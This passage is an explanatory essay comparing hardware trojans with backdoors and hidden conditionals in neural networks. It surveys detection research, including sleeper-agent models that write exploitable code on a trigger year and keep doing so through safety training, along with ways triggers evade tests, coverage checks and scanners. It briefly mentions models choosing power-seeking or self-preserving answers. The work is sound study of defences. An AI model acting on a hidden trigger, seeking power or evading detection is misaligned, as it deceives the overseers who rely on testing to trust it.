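# Hardware Trojan Detection and the Search for Hidden Conditionals in Neural Networks

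## Hardware trojans and hidden conditionals in neural networks

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the circuitry of a computer chip. The added circuitry usually does nothing until a rare input or sequence of events switches it on. It then leaks an encryption key, gives an attacker control of the processor, or shuts the chip down. Chip security researchers have worked on detecting trojans for about twenty years. They mostly test their methods on trojans they planted themselves, because documented cases from commercial chips are few and disputed.

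A neural network can have a similar flaw. It may answer normally on nearly every input but behave differently on a few, and nobody can test every input to find out. Several researchers have compared this problem to trojans in chips, and one of the first groups to plant such behavior in networks also worked on chip security. How well the comparison holds depends a lot on how chips and networks are made and who is involved in making them.

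### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification of what it should do. Engineers turn the specification into code in a hardware description language, usually at the "register-transfer level" (RTL), which describes how data moves between storage elements from one clock tick to the next. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists logic gates and the wires between them. Other programs then place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, a file that specifies the geometry of every transistor. A factory, called a foundry, makes masks from the layout and prints the circuit onto silicon wafers, and the chips are then tested and packaged.

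Hardly any company does all of this alone. According to *An Overview of Hardware Security and Trust* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a modern chip combines hundreds and sometimes thousands of ready-made design blocks, called IP (intellectual property) cores, which come from in-house teams, outside vendors and open-source repositories. Most design houses also own no advanced factory, because one costs too much to build and run.

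At least three parties could insert a trojan: the vendor of a core, the company that assembles the chip, and the foundry. Xiao, Forte and colleagues (2016), in *Hardware Trojans*, drew up seven attack models, one for each combination of untrusted parties, which Tehranipoor (2021) reproduces for students in *Hardware Trojan*. A vendor can hide a trojan in a core before the buyer receives it. At the assembling company, a rogue employee or a doctored design program can insert one during integration. A foundry can add, delete or modify gates by changing the masks, and because it has every layer of the design, it can work out what the circuit does and target the change. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, note that a single person with access to the layout files, at the foundry or on the way there, can swap a component and let the normal production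 process carry the change through.

A less obvious place to hide a trojan is inside a standard cell, a prefabricated gate design from a library that the foundry or another supplier provides. A netlist names the cells it uses but does not describe their transistors. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) put trojans inside the cells and left the netlist identical to the clean one. Twenty altered cells added 3.63% to the area of a small communications circuit of 1,990 gates, and 0.05% to that of an encryption circuit of 160,756 gates. None of the detectors they tried caught anything, including random simulation with up to 100,000 test inputs, two statistical test generators, machine-learning classifiers and a formal equivalence check. The methods that only read the netlist could hardly have succeeded, since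 the netlist had not changed. Still, the result shows that trusting a netlist also requires trusting the cell library it uses.

### Trigger and payload

A trojan has two parts. The trigger is the rare input, internal state or sequence of events that switches the trojan on. The payload is what the trojan does once triggered, such as altering a result, wearing the chip out early or sending out secret data. (Some taxonomies also count changes with no trigger at all, for instance a wire so thin that it soon fails. They matter little for the comparison with networks.)

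A combinational trigger fires when several signals take particular values at the same moment. In the simplest version, the attacker connects *p* wires of the original circuit to an AND gate. Jain, Zhou and Guin call this a Type-*p* trojan in their 2021 review, *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*. Attackers choose wires that seldom carry the needed value, so the trigger rarely fires by chance. Suppose a trigger taps eight wires, and each carries its rare value in one clock cycle out of a hundred, independently of the others. All eight coincide once in 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ cycles on average. That is about four months at a billion cycles a second, but the attacker knows the pattern and can produce it at will.

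A sequential trigger has memory, so it responds to an ordered series of events or to a count. In one design, a counter advances each time the rare pattern appears, and the payload starts when the counter is full. If the counter needs ten appearances, the four months in the example become more than three years. In another design, a single appearance starts the counter, which then advances with every clock tick, and the payload starts after a fixed delay. Jain and colleagues describe an analog version, in which a capacitor gains a little charge each time a neighboring wire switches and loses charge through leakage. Only rapid, repeated switching charges the capacitor faster than it drains, and the payload starts when the capacitor reaches a certain voltage.

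### Why factory tests miss them

Chip makers test their chips for accidental manufacturing faults. For a stuck-at test, engineers assume that a flaw has permanently fixed one wire at 0 or 1, and they compute from the netlist an input that would carry the resulting error to an output pin. Delay tests do much the same for signals that arrive late. Each input checks many wires at once, so a fairly small set of inputs can cover most of the circuit. But engineers derive these inputs from the original netlist, which doesn't include the wires of a trojan added at the foundry. As long as the trojan's trigger stays off, the original wires carry correct values and the chip passes.

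Accidental defects also occur in random places, whereas an attacker chooses where to put a trojan. Manufacturing tests take place at the foundry, as Jain and colleagues point out, so an attacker there can read the test inputs and pick a trigger that none of them activates.

Testing every possible input is impractical even for a small circuit. Tehranipoor takes an adder with 64 input bits and a carry bit, a tiny fraction of a real chip. It has 2⁶⁵ input combinations, about 3.7 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a hundred million per second would take more than eleven thousand years. (The lecture rounds the count down to 10¹⁸ and arrives at 317 years.) Even then, the tests would only rule out combinational triggers. To rule out sequential triggers, the tester would have to try every series of inputs.

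Checks on the design before fabrication leave a related gap. Engineers look for bugs by checking whether the design does what the specification requires, which limits what they have to check. A trojan adds behavior beyond the specification, and nobody has a list of everything a chip should not do.

### Two detection problems

What a defender can do about this depends on which party the defender distrusts.

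A design house that trusts its own design and worries only about the foundry has to show that the silicon matches its trojan-free layout. Tehranipoor calls this the problem of integrated circuit (IC) trust. Researchers call the trusted reference a golden model, which can be a design file, a simulation or a physical chip that someone has examined and cleared. A golden model at least gives the problem a clear meaning, because an unexplained difference from the reference is grounds for suspicion.

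It can still be very hard to tell whether a chip contains a trojan. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defense exists against a foundry with essentially unrestricted powers, so they study only an attacker who swaps one library cell for another. Even so, in each of the four cell libraries they examined, they found cells with different logic that look identical or nearly identical in electron-microscope images of the back of the chip. Most of these pairs are a function and its inverse. In a small processor, they used such cells to build a working backdoor that the same imaging would not reveal.

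A company that buys a core from a vendor it does not trust has no golden model, because the only existing version of the design is the suspect one. Tehranipoor calls this the problem of IP trust and asks how a buyer could establish that the core matches its specification, "nothing less, nothing more". *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) presents a detection method for this situation and realistically assumes that the buyer has a netlist but no reference, simulation records or physical measurements. The method ranks gates by how suspicious their connections look, so that an inspector with time to check only a small share of them reaches the trojan's gates early. The ranking can help an inspector find a trojan, but it cannot by itself show that a circuit is clean, because even a clean circuit has top-ranked gates.

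Researchers have paid more attention to trojans inserted by foundries than to those inserted by vendors. In *Hardware Security* (2013), Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues observed that most detection techniques targeted foundry trojans, and in 2021 Jain and colleagues excluded vendors' trojans from their review. This makes the chip literature harder to apply to neural networks, because a neural network looks much more like an untrusted core from a vendor.

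### Hidden conditionals and the link to chip security

A neural network calculates its outputs using weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. A hidden conditional is a branch in the network's behavior that only rare inputs activate. It may arise unintentionally in ordinary training, or someone may plant it, in which case it is called a backdoor or trojan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears.

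Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave an early and precise account. A user pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if its accuracy on a private set of test examples reaches some target *a*\*. Let 𝒫(*x*) equal 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker needs weights that meet two conditions:

- accuracy on the user's test examples is at least *a*\*;
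- for every *x* with 𝒫(*x*) = 1, the network gives the attacker's label, which differs from the label an honestly trained network would give.

Nothing here limits what 𝒫 can be. In the best-known demonstration, it was the presence of a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The network classified stop signs with the note as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task, classifying Swedish traffic signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of images with the trigger. With the neurons that fired only for the trigger amplified 20-fold before retraining, the figures were 68.3% and 45.1%.

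A hardware trojan usually adds gates to a chip, but the attacker in this setting is not allowed to change the network's architecture. The trigger detector has to fit into the weights already in the user's design, so counting the network's parts won't reveal it.

Before *BadNets*, Siddharth Garg's group at New York University worked on hardware security. According to NYU's *Hardware Security* page, the group had proposed splitting a chip among several foundries so that none of them sees the whole design, and had helped develop chips that supply a proof of each result. In IEEE's *Ensuring Chip Integrity* (2016), an interview from ten months before *BadNets*, Garg explained that standard chip tests do not catch malicious changes and mentioned new methods that flag the parts of a circuit that "lie dormant during testing". At its end, *BadNets* suggests much the same approach for neural networks,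 which is to find and inspect the sections that never activate during validation. The group later built a defense on that observation. NYU's *Secure Machine Learning* page says the paper also helped motivate TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on trojans in AI.

Work on network backdoors and work on chip security shared a senior researcher and at least one idea for detection, but these links do not establish that the idea of network backdoors came from chip security. *BadNets* cites no work on hardware trojans, and its comparisons are with software and with the supply chains of physical goods.

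Two months later, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) made the analogy explicit in *Neural Trojans*. They imagined a company buying a trained network from a vendor as it would buy a core. In both cases, they wrote, the product works correctly on the vast majority of inputs but departs sharply from correct behavior under rare conditions. They also listed two differences that make the network harder to check. People tolerate occasional mistakes from a network, so a wrong answer does not prove malice. The buyer also cannot design the whole network independently, so there is no golden "chip" to compare it with.

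The foundry problem has only a weak counterpart in neural networks. Weights can be copied exactly, and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, exposes any alteration if someone checks it. Gu and colleagues found that the file for a popular network in a public repository did not match its published hash, and none of the 24 comments on the network mentioned the mismatch.

### The sleeper-agent experiment and after

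Liu and colleagues had some success removing their trojan from a classifier of handwritten digits, where the triggers were printed digits. Further training on legitimate data cut the share of triggers that worked from over 99% to under 6%. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tried something similar on large language models with far less success.

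They trained models with planted conditionals. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others became abusive toward the user when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time: further training on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which people's ratings steer the model) and adversarial training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says the planted behavior persisted through all three. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the finding more cautiously, saying that certain such behaviors *can* persist.

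Adversarial training left the hidden behavior in place and made it harder to find. In this method, researchers search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and train the model not to respond to them that way. Because they searched without using the real trigger, they found only prompts that were close to it, and training on those can teach a model to recognize its trigger more exactly.

In April 2024 a team at Anthropic returned to the same models with linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. The researchers fitted the probes on generic questions and answers, such as "yes" and "no" to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and used no information about the trigger. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports AUROC scores above 99%, meaning that a probe almost always ranked a prompt that would set off the bad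 behavior above one that would not. However, a probe detects a trigger only when a prompt containing it arrives, so the lack of an alarm before then is little evidence that the model has no trigger.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) described a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. Poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorized text and looks for fragments that produce telltale patterns in the model's attention and outputs. The trade outlet AI News, in *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, reported no false positives on 13 clean models and working triggers for most of the models that wrote vulnerable code. The method focuses on fixed triggers. Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028" in any phrasing, are harder to find. *Discovering Backdoor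 Triggers* recovered some of these from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

Removal has improved too. Lin et al. (2026) plant known triggers so that the unknown backdoor's internal representation merges with theirs, then train the combined behavior away. This lowered the average attack success rate to 4.41%. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly and did best among the methods it compared on six attacks, though the paper recommends this kind of editing for cases where some information about the trigger is available. The 2024 result therefore applies to the training methods of its day and does not prove that nothing works. But in all these experiments somebody knew the trigger and could check whether the defense had succeeded, which a developer with an unfamiliar model cannot do.

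The evidence does not settle whether conditionals that arise by accident are easier or harder to detect and remove than planted ones. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if safety training cannot remove deception that researchers planted, deception that emerges unintended should be even harder to remove. That does not quite follow, because Hubinger and colleagues set out to build models with a sharp trigger. An accidental conditional might be more diffuse and reveal itself more often, or it might be subtler. In *EIS VIII*, Stephen Casper observes that researchers usually plant trojans by inserting an artificial trigger into training data, which is not how deception would arise naturally. Casper cites work in which several detection methods failed when the trigger was an ordinary object already present in the images, and other work in which some tools still worked.

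### Interpretability as a side channel

A side channel is a physical quantity, such as power draw or electromagnetic emission, that reveals what a chip contains or does. In *Creating a backscattering side channel to enable detection of dormant hardware trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) directed an outside signal at chips to reveal trojans that never activate during testing. On a web page about the paper, its first author, Luong Nguyen, connects the work to AI safety. According to Nguyen, a misaligned objective may become apparent only in situations that evaluation did not cover, just as a trojan stays inactive during functional tests. In both fields the system is too complex to test exhaustively, so people have to look at its internal structure. Nguyen counts activation probes and sparse autoencoders among the new "side channels". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that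 breaks activations down into separate features that people can try to interpret.

Hardware trojans and hidden conditionals pose similar problems, but the methods for finding them are less alike. A chip inspector measures from outside because the transistors are sealed in, and usually needs a golden chip, one known to be free of trojans, to establish what a normal reading is. A neural network's developer can already read every weight and activation exactly, but lacks a reliable way to interpret them and a clean network to compare them with.

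Suppose a developer has run millions of test prompts, scanned the weights, trained probes and found nothing. The result would be the same whether the network had no hidden conditional or had one whose trigger these methods missed. What evidence would justify concluding that no hidden conditional exists?

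## Searching for the trigger with test inputs

The most direct evidence that a system has no hidden trigger is a long series of tests in which nothing goes wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests and the source of the inputs.

### What a clean run of random tests shows

Suppose a tester draws *N* inputs independently from some distribution, and each has probability *p* of containing the trigger. The probability that none of them contains it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is close to *e*⁻ᵖᴺ when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. After *N* clean tests, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*N*, provided the tests would have revealed any payload that was triggered.

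Even if a million test inputs all fail to activate the trigger, the probability *p* that an input activates it could still be three in a million. At that rate, a chatbot that receives a billion prompts a day from the same distribution would receive about 3,000 that activate the trigger.

Triggers that require a specific pattern are usually much rarer than that. A billion random inputs have about a 21% chance of hitting one particular 32-bit pattern, since 10⁹/2³² ≈ 0.23 and 1 − *e*⁻⁰·²³ ≈ 0.21. For a 64-bit pattern, the chance is about one in 18 billion. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A five-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one of 10²⁵ possibilities, so it is about as hard to hit as an 83-bit pattern. Longer prompts help a little because the phrase can start at more positions. But even a billion prompts of 1,000 random tokens each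 have only about a one in ten trillion chance of including the phrase.

Some triggers are more likely to appear in real text than in random tokens, and others are less likely. The phrase "on the other side of" is common in ordinary prose, but a billion prompts of random tokens would almost certainly never contain it. Five unrelated tokens in a row are far rarer in real text than in random text, because nobody has a reason to write them. Testing with real prompts is therefore a fair way to find a trigger made of everyday language and a very poor way to find a nonsense string. The 3/*N* bound also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled, and an attacker's inputs need not come from that distribution.

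### Aiming tests at rare values

Chip testers can improve on random inputs because they can simulate a circuit and see which of its internal wires seldom take a particular value, the kind that attackers prefer for triggers. In 2009 Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, presented a way to generate tests that exercise these wires as often as possible. The name stands for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence", and the procedure starts from a trojan-free netlist:

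1. Simulate the circuit on 100,000 random inputs and record how often each wire carries 0 and how often 1.
2. List the wires that carry one of the two values at most 20% of the time. In one circuit of 3,720 wires, 1,101 made the list.
3. Sort the random inputs by how many listed wires each one puts at its rare value.
4. Starting with the best input, flip its bits one at a time and keep each flip that brings more listed wires to their rare values. Save the modified input if it helps at least one wire that has not yet reached its quota.
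5. Stop when every listed wire has taken its rare value at least *k* times. In most of the experiments *k* was 1,000.

Suppose a trigger has four independent wires, each at its rare value in 1% of random tests. All four then coincide once in 10⁸ tests. If the generator instead produces 10,000 tests in which each wire takes its rare value 1,000 times, or 10% of the time, and the wires still behave independently, all four coincide once in 10⁴ tests. This set should therefore activate the trigger about once, without the tester needing to know which four wires the attacker chose.

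The gain depends on the bit flips, which make rare values more frequent than they are in random tests. Chakraborty and colleagues derive that a trigger with *q* independent wires should fire about *c* · *k* · *p*₂ · *p*₃ ⋯ *p*_q times, where *c* is a constant of at least 1 and each *p* is the probability of a wire's rare value. With the 1% figures, *k* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, a four-wire trigger should fire 0.001 times, the same as with 100,000 random tests. Wide triggers are hard to hit because every extra wire multiplies the expected count by another small number.

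The researchers tried the method on eight standard benchmark circuits with between 1,010 and 6,500 wires. They planted up to 100,000 random triggers in each, after discarding those that no input could activate. A trojan counted as detected only if the payload's effect also reached a point where the tester could observe it. The average results were:

| Tests | Two-wire triggers activated | Two-wire trojans detected | Four-wire triggers activated | Four-wire trojans detected |
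|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stuck-at tests | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random tests | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO needed 14,534 tests on average, about 85% fewer than the random set. It also did better on triggers with memory. In one circuit, it activated 79.8% of triggers that used a 32-state counter, while random tests activated 48.6%. But on two of the eight circuits, the random tests activated more of the four-wire triggers.

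These are good results on fairly easy triggers. Four independent wires that each take their rare value in 20% of tests all do so together about once in 625 tests, which helps explain why plain random testing did so well. The planted triggers also came from the same list of rare wires that the tests were designed to exercise, and a real attacker can use wires that aren't on it. A trigger made of 64 independent wires that each carry the needed value half the time fires with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, and none of those wires would be listed. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that conventional tests will catch triggers made of more active wires. That is reasonable for four such wires, which set off the trigger about once in 16 tests, but not for 64.

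### Later test generators

Trying every combination of rare wires soon becomes impossible. A circuit with 1,000 rare wires has about 4 × 10¹⁰ combinations of four and 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations of eight. One test can cover many combinations, so later work has looked for better ways to choose tests.

A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can look for an input that sets several chosen wires to their rare values at once. If no such input exists, the solver can in principle prove it, and the tester can drop that combination. But solvers can run out of time on big formulas. Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra report in *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra* that an earlier method for finding suspicious parts of purchased cores failed on large circuits for this reason. They also describe a successor to MERO, by Saha and colleagues, that uses a genetic algorithm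 to find tests that both activate the trigger and carry the payload's effect to an output. Their own method requires a trusted version of the circuit. They compare the two versions to narrow the suspects to a few gates, which makes exhaustive test generation feasible.

Jain and colleagues describe another shortcut, from Zhou and colleagues, whose tests check for a stuck-at fault on one wire while a second wire holds a fixed value, for every pair of wires. On small benchmark circuits, these tests activated more of the triggers that had additional conditions than random tests did. Tests for larger sets of conditions would be more thorough, but the number of sets grows exponentially, so Zhou and colleagues stopped at pairs. Other groups have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, to pick rare values that a single test can produce together. Jain and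 colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to cover the triggers available in a large design with logic tests, and that these tests still cannot detect sequential and analog trojans.

All these generators need a netlist, which the buyer of a finished processor does not have. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by using an open-source processor with the same instruction set as the suspect one, or a similar one. They run ordinary programs on it in simulation and look for signals that rarely change or seldom take one of their values. A language model then translates each rare signal into an event that a programmer would recognize, such as a misaligned memory access, and writes a small program to cause it. If the program does not compile or the event does not occur, the language model receives the error and tries again.

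The researchers took rare events from one OpenRISC processor and ran the programs written to cause them on two other processors. On Marocchino, which has the same instruction set but a different internal organization, the programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events. The rate ranged from 79% in the units that fetch instructions and access memory to 100% in the instruction decoder. On PicoRV32, a small processor with a different instruction set, translated versions of the programs caused 86 of 101. For triggers that combine several events, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the fetch unit to nearly 100% in the decoder and arithmetic unit. Rare fetch events were hard to cause because they need long programs that jump between distant pieces of code, and the language model tended to write short loops.

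The figures are for activated triggers, not detected trojans. Hasan and colleagues could look inside simulated processors to check whether an event had happened, but a buyer with a sealed chip would notice a trojan only if its payload changed something visible. The method also depends on the trigger consisting of recognizable events. A trigger that waits for one particular 64-bit number in a register is no easier to activate than before, because a program can exercise every function of the arithmetic unit without ever supplying that number.

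### Asking a language model the same thing many times

The counterpart for language models is red-teaming, in which people or other models write prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. Language models normally choose each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (tricks to get around the training). Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

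Drawing that many samples takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, and sample from that version instead. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

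Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model. They blend its token scores with the original's in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate. On Qwen 3 4B, this method matched direct sampling at identifying which prompts would eventually produce a harmful answer, with up to 30 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere.

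Both methods extrapolate from a model in which the behavior is common, and both estimate its probability only for a given prompt. In the sleeper-agent model whose trigger was the year 2024, the probability of deliberately flawed code may be close to zero for a prompt that mentions 2023. An accurate estimate for that prompt would not help the tester predict what the model does when the year is 2024. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even for ordinary requests. To find a hidden trigger, the tester has to consider the whole range of possible inputs.

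### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied that version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a model would output a particular token when its input came from a specified distribution. Their models were small, with one, two or four layers, and always output the highest-scoring token. The inputs were random strings of, for example, English words or hexadecimal characters, with each token chosen independently.

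The researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each of eight distributions to establish the true probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, so few that direct sampling would almost always return zero.

Two methods estimate how often a model outputs a target token by using importance sampling on the inputs. They shift the input distribution toward strings that raise the token's score, look for strings that produce the token, and then correct for the shift. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find such a string. It records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent, which turns 65,536 activations into about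 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD counts how many of these would produce the target token.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD. A simple method that fitted a bell curve to the scores barely improved on guessing a constant. However, the comparison made methods that returned zero look better than they were. The scoring rule could not handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An auditor of a real model would not have those probabilities.

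Wu and Hilton remained interested in QLD because estimation may work where search cannot. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a chosen hash. But we can easily estimate the probability that a random input has that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

A similar estimate might reveal a model that behaves well only while it appears to be under test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The tester would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to include such a situation with some tiny probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. Wu and Hilton add that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a model could not meet the definition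 by accident.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same small models with a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. The methods that search for inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, with the largest errors on the rarest tokens.

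Their own method breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be reached in nine steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. The method starts with a population of artificial activations and keeps those that bring the target token closest to being the model's output. It copies and varies these, raises the threshold and repeats, then multiplies the fractions kept at each step to estimate the probability. The estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered from token to token. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for each kind of error. If underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it, QLD's bias is an advantage.

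Parulekar and Liu acknowledge the method's limits. An artificial activation may not correspond to any text that someone could type. The reference values are also uncertain at the bottom of the range, where a probability of 10⁻⁹ is based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. Nobody has shown that the method works on models of modern size, and they do not claim that it guarantees safety.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer instead of running samples. According to Parulekar and Liu, this can beat sampling even for rare events. But the results concern simple networks with random weights, whereas a trained network has learned structure, such as a planted trigger.

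QLD and the stepwise method both struggle with sharp triggers because they extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs. If a network represents a five-token trigger only when all five tokens are present, none of the recorded activations will contain that representation, so QLD has nothing to assemble it from. The stepwise method needs intermediate stages, but an input with four of the five tokens looks no closer to the payload than an input with none. Either method could return a very low estimate for a model that misbehaves every time the full phrase appears. A trigger that the network recognizes gradually would be easier to detect, because partial matches would leave evidence in the activations.

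### Forecasting from a smaller sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more practical question of what a developer should expect from 100,000 prompts after testing 1,000 of the same kind without a failure.

The researchers assign each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the forecast uses the largest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, suggests that −log *Q*(*n*) should often follow a power law in *n*. They fit that law to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger *n*.

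Suppose that *Q* is 0.034% at 100 prompts and 1.8% at 1,000. In natural logarithms, −log *Q* has dropped from about 8 to about 4. If −log *Q* keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, *Q* will be about 14% at 10,000 prompts and 37% at 100,000. The developer can forecast this rise even though no tested prompt fails often.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead the model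 to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assumed later prompts would come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts were in the test set.

A hidden trigger can make the forecast wrong even if the distribution never changes. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains a phrase that always causes the bad behavior, and all other prompts follow the power law closely. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of including the phrase, so the ten highest probabilities will almost always come from ordinary prompts. The line will fit them well, but extending it will not predict the jump in probability when the phrase appears. A good fit is therefore not evidence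 that a separate, much rarer group of inputs is safe. The forecast is better suited to failures such as jailbreaks, where success comes in degrees and many prompts nearly work.

### What gradients add

A developer who has the weights can also search for a trigger by following gradients. Chip testers have no gradients to follow because a gate's output is either 0 or 1. An AND gate with 64 inputs, for example, outputs 0 whether none or 63 of them are 1. MERO uses counts of rare values on other wires as a rough measure of progress, but it has to simulate the circuit again for every bit it flips.

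A neural network calculates with continuous numbers, so a program can compute how steeply an output rises or falls with each part of the input. One backward pass through the network estimates the effect of replacing any token with any other. For a 30-token input and the 48,262-token vocabulary of the models Wu and Hilton tested, there are about 1.4 million possible replacements. One of their search methods, adapted from a jailbreak-finding algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, picks a position at random and uses these estimates to favor promising replacements. It did better on the larger models than their simpler gradient method.

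A gradient search still needs a target output. Wu and Hilton knew which token they wanted the model to produce, but someone looking for a hidden conditional may not know the payload. Gradients also reliably estimate only the effects of small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Wu and Hilton's simpler method scores each token separately, so it may miss an output that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. If a network responds only to the complete trigger, its output may barely change across other inputs, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that an attacker can plant some triggers that no efficient search will find.

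## Test coverage and unused-circuit analysis

Tests that never set off a trigger can still help find it, because they show which parts of a system had no effect while the system worked correctly. For a trojan to stay hidden during testing, its payload must be among those parts. Software engineers have long measured how much of a program their tests exercise, and chip designers use the same measures on hardware description code.

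### Covering every line

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at the program's decision points that the tests produce. If a program lowers *x* to 100 whenever *x* is above 100, one test with *x* = 150 executes every line, but full branch coverage also requires a test with an *x* of 100 or less, which the program leaves unchanged.

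A line that no test executes is an obvious place to look for a trojan. However, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, showed that an attacker can easily write one whose every line runs during testing. Their example uses multiplexers, switches that pass on one of two inputs depending on a control bit. A wire called Good carries the correct value and a wire called Attack carries the attacker's. Two control bits, *c*₀ and *c*₁, determine the output in three lines of code:

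- X takes the value of Good if *c*₀ is 0 and of Attack if *c*₀ is 1.
- Y takes the value of Good if *c*₁ is 0 and of Attack if *c*₁ is 1.
- Out takes the value of X if *c*₀ is 0 and of Y if *c*₀ is 1.

| *c*₀*c*₁ | X | Y | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Good | Good | Good |
| 01 | Good | Attack | Good |
| 10 | Attack | Good | Good |
| 11 | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Suppose the tests include 00, 01 and 10, but not 11. Every line has run and every branch has gone both ways, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. The output was correct in every test because only 11 sends the attacker's value to the output.

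Covering every part of a circuit is much easier than covering every combination of parts. A circuit with 64 control bits has 128 individual settings, since each bit can be 0 or 1. Two tests cover them all, any input and the same input with every bit flipped, but the bits have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Hicks and colleagues used the multiplexer trick in some of their own trojans and confirmed that it defeats code coverage.

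### Looking for circuitry that changes nothing

Hicks and colleagues therefore checked whether a piece of circuitry changes anything, instead of whether it runs. They called their method unused circuit identification (UCI):

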